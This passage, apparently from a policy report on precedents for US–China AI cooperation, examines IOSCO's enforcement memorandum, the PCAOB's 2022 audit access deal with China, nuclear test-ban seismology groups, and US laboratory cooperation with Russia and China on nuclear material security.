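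South Korea and Uruguay both took this route. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight* reported that IOSCO had moved them from Appendix B to the list of full signatories after assessors found that they had closed the gaps in their powers. By then, in 2010, IOSCO had accepted 67 jurisdictions. Another 43 had completed verification but still had legal obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*. IOSCO had told each jurisdiction which powers it lacked and would not admit it without them, so the screening probably had a direct effect on at least some of the new laws, though some jurisdictions might have changed their laws anyway.

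IOSCO encouraged this by making signing a condition of full membership, so a regulator that stayed out lost standing in the organisation. The group that screens applicants will also review a draft law on request, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report* for 2024, so a government can find out whether a bill is good enough before its parliament votes on it. Regulators also had their own reason to cooperate, since the powers they needed for foreign requests would be useful in domestic cases.

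The screening establishes whether a regulator is able to help, but cannot show whether it will be willing to when a request concerns a powerful company or a politician's relative. IOSCO relies on the signatories as a group to deal with members that don't cooperate. They can recommend giving a non-compliant member more time, reviewing its conduct, publicising its failure, suspending it or expelling it. In 2024 IOSCO adopted a compliance handbook that set time limits for these steps and created a small group to sort incoming cases.

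### From 56 exchanges a year to more than 6,000

The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 86 by its tenth anniversary (Mondo Visione, *The IOSCO MMoU Ten Years of Enhancing Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation*). By the end of 2024, 130 of the 157 eligible members had signed. IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026) gives a total of 131 in February 2026.

Use of the memorandum grew much faster than membership. IOSCO counted 56 exchanges of information in 2003, 526 in 2006, 5,532 in 2021 and 6,359 in 2024. The 2024 total, which includes exchanges under a newer version of the memorandum, is about 49 per signatory. These counts don't measure how quickly regulators answered or how many cases the answers helped to win. But regulators would be unlikely to send thousands of requests a year, each with a written account of the investigation, if they usually got nothing useful back.

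The newer version, the enhanced memorandum, dates from 2017. IOSCO wrote it because markets had become more connected and technology had changed how people break securities law, according to IOSCO's *Text of the EMMoU*. Its signatories can also obtain and share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records. They can compel people to attend interviews and advise each other on freezing assets, as Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, explains in *IOSCO EMMOU*.

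Far fewer regulators have signed the enhanced memorandum than the original. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. IOSCO had expected members to apply faster, and it set up a working group to find out why they had not. One likely reason is that the original remains in force for as long as any signatory wants to use it, and signing either version meets IOSCO's expectation of its members. A regulator that has signed the original therefore loses little by delaying the enhanced version, whereas one that had signed neither could not become a full member.

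New domestic laws can also disrupt a working arrangement. IOSCO members needed a further administrative arrangement in 2019 to keep transferring personal data between European regulators and others under European data protection rules. By the end of 2024, 63 members had signed it.

### Why China kept American audit inspectors out

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. An auditor checks a company's accounts and keeps working papers, which record what it examined and why it accepted the figures. Without the papers, an inspector sees only the auditor's conclusion. When a Chinese company sells shares in New York, its auditor is often a firm in mainland China or Hong Kong, where the papers are kept.

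Under the IOSCO memorandum, a regulator sends a request and waits for another regulator's answer. The PCAOB wanted to choose which audits to examine, read the complete papers and question the auditors. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules limiting American regulators' access to audit documents, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*. The Chinese authorities also insisted on reviewing the papers before the PCAOB saw them, so its inspectors could not be sure that the papers were complete.

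Other governments had raised similar legal objections, and the PCAOB had dealt with them by agreement. It had signed arrangements with more than 20 foreign authorities over more than a decade, according to the board's 2021 report, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China Hong Kong Determinations*. It had either failed to reach an agreement with China or failed to get one carried out.

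The SEC and the CSRC signed a non-binding memorandum on cooperation in 1994, and in October 2012 the PCAOB announced a deal that was supposed to let it make observation visits, as Mondaq's *PCAOB Announces Agreement With China On Production Of Audit Work Papers* recounts. In May 2013 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed a memorandum on exchanging audit documents for investigations.

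Accounting Today's *PCAOB Signs Enforcement Cooperation Agreement with Chinese Regulators* called the agreement a breakthrough but noted that it gave the PCAOB no right to carry out inspections. An inspection is a routine check of an audit firm's work, while an investigation starts from a suspected violation. The gap was serious because a regulator that can only investigate has to learn of suspected violations from other sources. Even for investigations, the CSRC decided case by case what to release, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered Into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators*.

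The original announcement, PCAOB (2013), now begins with a note that Chinese cooperation "has not been sufficient" to give the board timely access to documents and testimony. Under the memorandum, the CSRC could decide how much to cooperate, and it faced no obvious penalty for refusing. It also had less to gain from the exchange than an IOSCO signatory does, because many Chinese companies sold shares in the United States but few American companies did so in China.

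### The threat to remove Chinese companies

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, the PCAOB would decide each year whether a foreign authority's position prevented it from completely inspecting and investigating audit firms. As the law stood in 2022, if the PCAOB found that it was prevented for three years in a row, counting from 2021, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that had used those firms throughout.

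The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It identified 15 audit firms there that had signed reports for 191 public companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. If nothing changed, the third finding would come in 2023.

In March 2022 the PCAOB opened three investigations, two into mainland firms and one into a Hong Kong firm. China softened its position in April, according to the law firm Orrick (2022), when the CSRC began helping the PCAOB get the documents it had asked for. On 26 August the PCAOB, the CSRC and the Ministry of Finance signed a Statement of Protocol.

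The protocol gave the PCAOB sole discretion to choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine. Its staff could read complete working papers, keep what they needed and question anyone involved in an audit. The SEC's *Statement of Protocol*, a set of questions and answers, calls the protocol the most detailed and prescriptive arrangement the PCAOB had reached with any country.

China did get one concession on sensitive material. Inspectors could view but not take away a limited set of "restricted data", such as information that identifies individuals. JD Supra's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* explains that they would still see this data without redactions, and that the PCAOB had accepted the same method in some other countries. China could therefore protect personal data without deciding what the inspectors could see.

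### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB treated the signed protocol as "only a first step" and tested it by having more than 30 staff work in Hong Kong over nine weeks from September to November 2022. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual.

According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the inspectors chose two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They started with five audits and later added three, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. The firms and the Chinese authorities had no say in the choice and learned of it only after the protocol was signed.

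The inspectors picked audits of the kind China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, and read thousands of pages. To test whether they could also keep documents, they asked for one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB had given the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing. The CSRC arranged for them to appear, and PCAOB staff finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned.

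On 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings, which reset the three-year clock. Its staff had found many potential deficiencies in the audits. The board considered their type and number normal for a first inspection in any country, but the reports were not yet final. The board's chair, Erica Williams, warned in a statement against treating the decision as "a clean bill of health" for the firms (PCAOB, 2022). Gensler, then chair of the SEC, also stressed that the decision concerned access, not audit quality.

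The inspectors reviewed eight audits, a small share of the work of firms that had recently signed reports for 191 companies. Investors could learn little about audit quality from so small a sample. The eight audits were better evidence of access, because the inspectors had chosen cases that China was especially likely to withhold. But the Chinese authorities knew that this was a test and knew the consequences of failing it, so their behaviour that autumn is weaker evidence of how they would behave in later years.

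The PCAOB planned to resume regular inspections in early 2023 and could make a new finding at any time if China obstructed them. In September 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings in effect, so the board was not formally accusing China of blocking inspections at that point. The board must reconsider the matter at least once a year, so the 2025 listing does not establish how much access the PCAOB has in 2026. It also does not show how many audits the PCAOB has examined since 2022 or how readily China has produced the audit papers.

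### Trust or pressure

One explanation for the change is that the agencies had gradually built enough trust. They had been signing agreements since 1994, and the 2013 memorandum had created a way to request documents. The PCAOB had also learned from other countries how to deal with secrecy laws, such as by having inspectors view sensitive data without removing it. Its agreements with more than 20 other authorities are good evidence that patient work between specialists is often enough.

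Pressure from the new US law explains why China gave way in 2022 better than trust does. The same three bodies had signed the 2013 memorandum, and nine years of working under it had not produced timely access even for investigations. China softened its position within about four months of the first finding under the new law. Williams said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had reason to flatter Congress, which had created her agency and passed the law, but the timing supports her. A single case can't rule out other causes, and Beijing may have changed its mind about how much secrecy these audit papers needed. Even then, it would have had little reason to act so quickly without a deadline.

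The threat of a trading ban would not have been enough on its own, because China also had to believe that opening the files would end the threat. Suppose that a government would lose 10 units by opening the files and 40 from a ban. If it refuses, it expects a ban with probability *p*. If it opens the files, it still expects a ban with probability *q*. Its expected loss is 40*p* if it refuses and 10 + 40*q* if it opens them, so it should open them only if *p* − *q* is greater than 1/4. With *p* at 60 per cent and *q* at 5 per cent, the expected loss is 24 from refusing and 12 from opening. If *q* is 45 per cent instead, the expected loss from opening is 28, and the same threat fails.

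The PCAOB's technical work kept *q* low. It defined complete access in advance, tested each part of that definition, and withdrew its findings when China passed. Politicians demanding "more transparency" would have been harder to satisfy, because they could always have asked for more. The board's independence from trade negotiators probably helped too, since it had no other demands to attach.

So market access better explains why China agreed, while the agencies' experience explains how they were able to write an agreement that worked and check it within four months. This kind of pressure requires one side to control something the other wants badly, and there is no obvious equivalent in the US-China talks on AI incidents. A ban would also have hurt American investors who held the shares, which made it harder to carry out, and the threat weakens each time a Chinese company moves its listing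 from New York to another exchange.

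## Government seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Two groups of government scientists studied whether a country could detect a secret nuclear test on a rival's territory. The first met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed on a worldwide monitoring network in seven weeks. New data undermined its estimates within months, and the treaty talks that relied on them never fully recovered. The second group, mostly seismologists, worked from 1976 to 1996 on how to collect and exchange seismic data, and the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban treaty used its work.

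### The Conference of Experts

By 1957 American and Soviet diplomats had both suggested a ban on nuclear testing as a first step in arms control, but the Americans wanted a system for catching violations before any political agreement, while the Soviets wanted the ban first. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted Eisenhower's condition in May 1958.

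The experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada on one side, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. The physicist James Fisk led the Western delegation and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Eastern one. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that the American scientists would treat their task as purely technical and need no political guidance. The Soviet Union included a senior diplomat, Tsarapkin, as a full member of its delegation.

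The fullest account of the negotiations is Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), which draws on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists who took part. They report that the American delegation had little more than five weeks to prepare. When the physicist Hans Bethe reported to the National Security Council that April, its members spent about 40 minutes on how a ban would affect the military balance and about five on how to detect violations.

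Underground tests were the hardest to detect. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris, but one deep underground may produce no sign at the surface except a tremor much like a small earthquake. Most American seismologists relied on the first movement of the ground to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every seismograph should register an outward movement first, whereas an earthquake usually pushes outward in some directions and pulls inward in others. This method works only if the first movement stands out from the ground's constant background vibration.

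The Americans had only one deep underground nuclear explosion to check this against, the Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). A station in Alaska, about 2,350 miles away, recorded it, but its staff might have missed the signal if the government had not announced the test in advance.

### The threshold

No network of control posts, the stations that would listen for tests, could identify every explosion, but a network with more posts could identify smaller ones. The experts could not say how many posts were needed until somebody decided how small an explosion the network had to identify. That decision depended on how much a country could gain from secret tests of small weapons and how much risk its rivals would accept. Jacobson and Stein regard it as a political judgment for the highest level of government. Several scientists urged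 the Eisenhower administration to choose a minimum size, but the administration left the question to the delegation in Geneva.

The experts discussed three networks.

| Network | Control posts | Western estimate of what it could do underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | Identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
| American calculation | About 650 | Identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
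| Compromise presented by the British | About 170 on land, plus ships | Recognise as natural about 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton one |

Two young American physicists had calculated how many posts the second network would need for a 90 per cent success rate at 1 kiloton. Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept that many. The British delegation then presented the third network, in which each post would have about 10 seismic sensors (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*).

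Fisk suggested a report that listed all three networks with their strengths and limits and left the choice to governments. Fedorov would agree only to a report with a single network. Fisk tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered the British network an acceptable risk but got no answer. On 11 August the two sides agreed on a version of the British network anyway. For the next three years, negotiators treated its 170 to 180 posts as the fixed basis for their talks.

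The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from explosions of about 5 kilotons. Inspectors could visit the sites, but each team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*.

The Western scientists tried to keep politics out. They refused to discuss how many foreigners should work at each post, and they asked Washington to approve the wording on flights over national territory to collect air samples. But their choice of network had larger political consequences, because it implied how much secret testing the United States would tolerate and how far the Soviet Union would have to open its territory. Dulles had encouraged this confusion of technical and political questions by suggesting before the conference that the experts might call an imperfect system "good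 enough" if it had a 75 per cent chance of catching a violation.

The conference announced that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, with certain capabilities and limitations. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban based on the experts' report. He also offered to stop American tests for a year once negotiations began, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own.

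### Two more explosions

Before the talks opened on 31 October, the United States carried out several more underground tests in Nevada. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave seismologists enough data to check the conference's estimates.

The Rainier figure turned out to be too high. Seismologists measure a tremor's magnitude on a logarithmic scale and average the readings from several stations. For Rainier, they had averaged seven nearby stations that recorded the explosion and left out three at similar distances that did not. Those seven stations also gave higher readings for Logan and Blanca than a larger set of 17 did. The seismologists therefore lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

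This small correction had a large effect because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. If an explosion of a given size makes a weaker tremor than expected, more earthquakes match it in strength. The US government now thought that about twice as many earthquakes a year matched an explosion of any given size. It also concluded that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the background vibration, rather than twice, to be reliable.

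Together these changes meant that the network could do at 20 kilotons roughly what the experts had promised at 5. A panel led by the scientist Lloyd Berkner estimated that 1,500 earthquakes a year equivalent to 5 kilotons or more would go unidentified. It thought that existing technology could reduce this to 300, partly by giving each post 100 seismometers instead of 10. The panel's instructions, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, were to look for improvements that did not increase the number of staffed posts, so the earlier compromise on that number constrained later technical work.

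On 5 January 1959 the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, gave the new data to the Soviet delegation without proposing what to do about it. Jacobson and Stein explain that some State Department officials thought the government could not agree on a reasonable proposal. The government still had no policy on the smallest explosion the network must identify, so it had no agreed way to judge how much the loss of accuracy mattered.

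Tsarapkin refused to reopen the subject, arguing that scientists could always discover something new and that political negotiations needed a fixed basis. The Americans could reasonably answer that a treaty should not rely on figures they now believed were wrong. But the Soviet Union had agreed to a particular number of posts, and the new figures seemed to require more posts or many more inspections. Wadsworth later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations".

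A second problem emerged the same month. Edward Teller, who directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore and opposed a test ban, had asked scientists to look for ways to evade the network. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. In theory, this could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a 1-kiloton one. Bethe, who had presented a paper at the 1958 conference arguing that such concealment was impossible, now accepted Latter's theory.

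### The same data, read two ways

The Soviet Union eventually agreed to another technical meeting, which took place in November and December 1959. According to Barth, the scientists divided along national lines on nearly every disputed point. No Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph that had recorded the new tests, and no American criticised it. The Soviets considered readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions unreliable and wanted to exclude them, but the Americans kept them.

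Each side then fitted a line to the data, relating the magnitude *M* of an explosion to its yield *Y* in kilotons. The Americans got *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviets got *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas give the same answer at about 45 kilotons and diverge as explosions get smaller. The two sides therefore disagreed most about the small explosions that a violator would have the best chance of hiding. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviets first estimated 7,400 and then 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

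Politics influenced these readings, but the scientists did not just say what their governments wanted. Bethe supported a test ban and Latter opposed one, yet both defended the theory of muffled explosions at the meeting. At a later meeting on seismic research, Soviet scientists took positions that Soviet diplomats then had to withdraw, which embarrassed their government.

American estimates of the number of unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union also proved too high. The usual estimate had been 60 to 100 a year above magnitude 4.75, the level at which the United States had proposed to allow inspections. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found that there were probably only 10 to 15. Until then, the Americans had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year, possibly more than there were events to inspect.

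The United States presented the Vela results in Geneva but did not ask for another joint technical report. Its ambassador said the negotiators should work on a test ban instead of on scientific conclusions. In 1963 the two countries and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States could monitor most such tests from outside Soviet territory, so the treaty needed no international network. The treaty did not ban underground tests, and Ringdal (1987) notes that it mainly moved testing underground without greatly reducing the number of tests.

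### Measuring, and deciding what is enough

Scientists can agree on what a seismic network can measure and still disagree about whether the network is good enough. Suppose a network has a 10 per cent chance of identifying any one secret test, independently of the others. If a rival needs five tests to develop a weapon, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. One minister might think this is enough to deter the rival. Another might believe that a single test would give the rival most of what it wants, in which case the relevant chance is only 10 per cent. Both accept the seismologists' figure, and better seismology cannot settle their disagreement unless it greatly raises the chance of identifying a test.

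Agreeing how to measure is mostly a coordination problem, though a common method may favour one side, as the quarrel over seismographs showed. But when a country disputes what level of detection is sufficient, it is also disputing how much of its own territory it must open and how much cheating it can tolerate. Similarly, two AI safety institutes could run joint tests without agreeing on what result should stop a company from releasing a model.

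Jacobson and Stein found that policymakers had particular difficulty when scientists mixed the two questions without making it obvious. Teller's hostility to a test ban was easy to see and discount, but it was harder to tell whether an adviser who gave a precise-looking number had picked it from the optimistic or pessimistic end of a wide range. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the scientists who advised Eisenhower before the 1958 conference gave weaker warnings about the evidence than they should have because they hoped for a more orderly world.

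### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden had suggested a different use of seismologists during the 1962 talks. Its delegate, Alva Myrdal, told the conference that about 800 seismological stations were already operating around the world. Sixty-five countries had reported a French underground test to an American government agency within six weeks. She wanted to use these stations because they were cheaper and because she thought scientists would lose interest in a network that only policed a treaty. If they could continue their normal research, they would have their own reasons to keep the stations running and share the data.

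Sweden later proposed a standing group to study the technical side of verification. Governments still disagreed about whether a complete test ban could be verified, and the group offered a way to make some progress, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The Geneva disarmament conference, which included governments from both Cold War blocs, set up the group on 22 July 1976. It became known as the Group of Scientific Experts, and most of its members were seismologists. Governments appointed them, according to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological centre, so they were not independent academics acting in a private capacity.

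The group's subject was limited to international cooperation "to detect and identify seismic events". It could study how stations should record tremors and exchange the results without first deciding what level of detection would justify a treaty. Governments could therefore take part without committing themselves to a ban. Countries continued to test, carrying out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests in the three decades after the 1963 treaty.

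The group met about twice a year and had held 32 formal sessions by August 1991, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired sessions in 1986, August 1991 and August 1996, when the group met for the forty-fifth time. The 1958 experts, by contrast, had seven weeks to understand one another's methods, and some of the Western scientists spent part of their preparation learning the basics of their colleagues' fields.

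The group also tested its designs in three worldwide trials. It reported on the second in March 1992. For the third, it tried out new and revised concepts for an international monitoring system and planned a realistic test of how quickly the system could collect data, according to *GSETT 3* (1994). Full-scale operation began on 1 January 1995.

Repeated trials made mistakes easier to correct. In 1958, governments began treaty talks on the basis of an untested network, so correcting an estimate reopened a political bargain. The later group could change a design between trials without asking any government to give up a concession. Unlike the earlier experts, the group also had experience running a joint system before anyone had to rely on that system to accuse another country of cheating.

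### From the trials to the treaty

By March 1994 the disarmament conference had a committee working on a complete test ban. The planned monitoring system would combine seismic stations with networks to detect radioactive material, very low-pitched sound in the air and sound in the sea, all supported by an international data centre. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, largely because the Group of Scientific Experts had already worked out and tested the basic principles. In August 1996 the group reported on what its third trial meant for the seismic part of the treaty's system.

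Some of its members then helped put the system into operation. Frode Ringdal, who wrote that assessment, led work on verification for the treaty's preparatory commission from 1997 to 2016. According to NORSAR, he also organised a five-year effort by specialists from about twenty countries to make the seismic network better at locating events.

One could object that the group looks successful only because a treaty later used its work. If governments had not returned to the subject in the 1990s, the same sessions and trials might now look like twenty years of activity that restrained nobody. Technical work can also help governments avoid a decision. Jacobson and Stein observe that American officials who wanted a test ban and those who doubted its wisdom could both support technical conferences in 1959, because the conferences committed them to neither view.

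The objection is right about what led to the treaty. The group worked for most of its existence without ending nuclear testing, and the third trial began after treaty negotiations were under way, when governments had an additional reason to take part. But the treaty alone does not explain why seismic monitoring was ahead of the other three technologies, since negotiators wanted all four. Earlier national research must account for some of that lead, but Ringdal gives much of the credit to the group. He was close to its work and had reason to think well of it, though the trials were under way before the treaty existed. The group had prepared a system that governments could use once they wanted a ban, and had not needed to settle whether testing should be banned.

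## Nuclear weapons laboratories: sharing safety methods with a rival

The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts only had to share measurements. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories went further and helped Russian and Chinese institutes protect the material used to make bombs. In Russia this grew into a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese programme was much smaller and ended in 1999 amid allegations of espionage.

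### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy decided in June 1962 to buy PALs for all American nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Records published by the National Security Archive, a research group, give two reasons for the locks: an ally might seize a weapon, or a mentally ill person might try to fire one.

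A country has reason to want its rival's weapons locked, since it is a likely target if someone fires them without permission. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent for AI. But it warns that helping China make its AI safer could also help China build more capable AI. It suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting instead of technical matters may be less risky.

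Kennedy's decision shows how a safety device can lead to larger deployments. He stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until there were plans to fit them with PALs. A rival that trusts its locks might likewise place more weapons in more locations. If a lock halves the chance that someone misuses any one weapon, but the owner then deploys twice as many, the expected number of incidents stays the same.

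In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that simple safety technologies are easier for countries to share than complex ones. A country can explain a simple device in general terms. Sharing a complex one requires practical know-how that specialists learn by working together, so they need established ties and enough trust to risk exposing sensitive information.

Besides complexity, there was a legal objection to helping China. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought home a request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986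 to 1997, told the department in 1994 that China might since have received help with PALs from Russia. If so, the refusal did not keep the technology from China.

Other safety improvements are part of the weapon's design, which makes them harder to separate from improvements in its performance. In October 1994 Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out a test that same week without telling him. According to the researcher Hui Zhang, whose book Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads that later enabled China to put several on one missile. The scientists may still have been telling the truth about safety, since China claimed that a test in July 1996 demonstrated explosives that are less likely to go off by accident.

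### Why the Russian laboratories agreed

American and Soviet weapons scientists knew each other before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1990, scientists from the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories were in Moscow for technical discussions related to the test ban talks. Hecker (2017) recounts that Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Russia's first atomic energy minister, invited them on the spot to Sarov, a secret nuclear city then called Arzamas-16. They came home with proposals for joint work. A photograph in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) shows the directors of the two American laboratories arriving in Sarov in February 1992.

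Hecker told Los Alamos National Laboratory in an interview that his greatest concern was "loose nukes", meaning poorly guarded nuclear material and the possibility that experts or their knowledge would leave the country. On the 1992 visit, he was impressed by the Russians' calculations of how a bomb implodes, done on far weaker computers than his laboratory's. Both sides had long experience designing weapons, so the Americans were less likely to reveal anything the Russians did not already know.

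The Soviet Union had produced about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 200 tonnes of plutonium. As little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium could make a bomb. The Soviet security system was meant to stop terrorists and American spies, and nobody had considered that workers might steal the material, a Russian official told Stern (1996), in *U.S. Assistance Programs for Improving MPC&A in the Former Soviet Union*. (MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting.)

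Soviet accounting rules allowed each site to lose a certain amount of material without explanation. The official compared this to letting drivers deliver vodka with a few bottles missing, where every driver took great care and kept the permitted number for himself. At Podolsk, a worker stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over a long period by staying within the limit. Some plants had also hidden surplus plutonium to meet future production quotas, so even an accurate inventory of the declared stock would miss it.

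### Why the laboratories moved faster

The United States used two programmes to improve controls on this material. Under the first, it agreed in 1993 to work with the governments of Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and later Belarus. The Defense Department paid for this from its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Congress had created in 1991 to help former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. The Department of Energy started the second in April 1994, and its laboratories worked directly with Russian nuclear facilities. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), an audit for Congress, gives the following figures up to the end of fiscal year 1995.

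| | Between governments | Between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| First year counted | 1991 | 1994 |
| Money committed | $59 million | $17 million |
| Money spent | About $4 million | $14 million |
| Share spent | About 7% | About 82% |

The government programme stalled partly because Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, refused to let the programme's experts into facilities that held weapons-usable material. Until January 1995, they could work only on a production line for low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. The formal agreements also gave American officials audit rights, and the programme had to use American goods and services as far as possible. Defense Department officials told GAO that these requirements caused further delay.

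The laboratories did not have to meet those conditions. They could buy equipment from other suppliers and negotiate directly with the people who ran a site. They also faced less suspicion. Stern observes that many of the officials who had run the old system for keeping Americans out were still in their jobs. An American official told her that persuading them to accept visits had taken "a prolonged period of socialization".

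By early 1996 the laboratory programme had upgraded controls at two research reactors, including one in Moscow with about 80 kilograms of weapons-usable material. At the Moscow reactor, it had strengthened the building's physical protection, controlled who could enter and installed a computerised accounting system. It had also supplied three weapons facilities and two civilian research facilities with monitors that detect nuclear material leaving a site.

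These projects covered only a small part of the 80 to 100 sites that needed work. The government programme was also making progress by then, and in July 1995 it installed protective equipment at a Minatom plant that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. Defense Department officials objected that GAO's draft presented the two programmes as competing rather than complementary, and GAO changed the report.

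The laboratories still depended on their governments. Their money came from the Department of Energy and the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, and adding two more sites required an agreement between the department and Minatom. American officials also had limited access to the most sensitive buildings, so they could not always check how the Russians used the equipment. The department planned to pay Russian laboratories only after they delivered clearly defined work, and to use indirect evidence where inspectors could not go.

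In fiscal year 1996 the Department of Energy took over both programmes. It expected to spend $400 million over seven years on about 80 facilities, although GAO thought the cost could exceed $1 billion. Stern warned that merging the efforts into one centrally managed government programme could destroy the flexibility that had made them successful. The larger programme was not short of money. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reports that it spent $449.2 million from 1996 to 1999, more in four years than the department had originally expected to spend in seven.

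The laboratories also discussed the safety and security of warheads. In a round table published in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023), a Russian participant who had vetted joint projects said this work was important and "not too sensitive" for cooperation. His job suggests that the laboratories managed the risk by letting specialists who understood the weapons reject projects that came too close to secrets.

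### How the Russian programme ended

Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, wrote that nearly 25 years after the Soviet collapse, none of the West's worst fears had come true. Nobody had stolen or sold a nuclear weapon, and losses of nuclear material had been minimal. The programme does not deserve all the credit, because Russian guards and officials also wanted to prevent theft. Hecker helped found the programme and has an obvious interest in its reputation. But the Podolsk theft showed that Russian sites had real weaknesses, and the new equipment addressed some of them directly.

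The joint work had largely ended by 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. Hostility was probably only one reason. According to a National Academies summary, Congress had set a deadline for finishing the work on nuclear material in Russia, and GAO suggested in December 2010 that Congress consider extending it. Having set a deadline, Congress had evidently never intended to pay for Russian security indefinitely.

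The programme's history is weak evidence that technical ties survive political hostility. In *A Conversation with Lev Dmitrievich Ryabev* (Hecker, 2023), Ryabev, a former Soviet atomic energy minister, said that an earlier joint experiment on verifying nuclear tests had been like a dam breaking, and that it made people ready to cooperate when the Soviet Union dissolved. He also said the political situation at the time was favourable. The scientists' ties helped the two governments act quickly when both wanted to, and the programme grew during a decade of fairly good relations.

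### A narrower programme with China

Hecker wanted a similar programme with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. In 1994 Yang Fujia, a physicist who had arranged many of the early contacts, advised him to come either as a scientist and deal directly with the academy, or as an official and deal with the defence authorities in Beijing. "No mixing," he added. Hecker found that the academy's director could approve foreign visits and scientific cooperation himself, as long as no foreign officials were involved.

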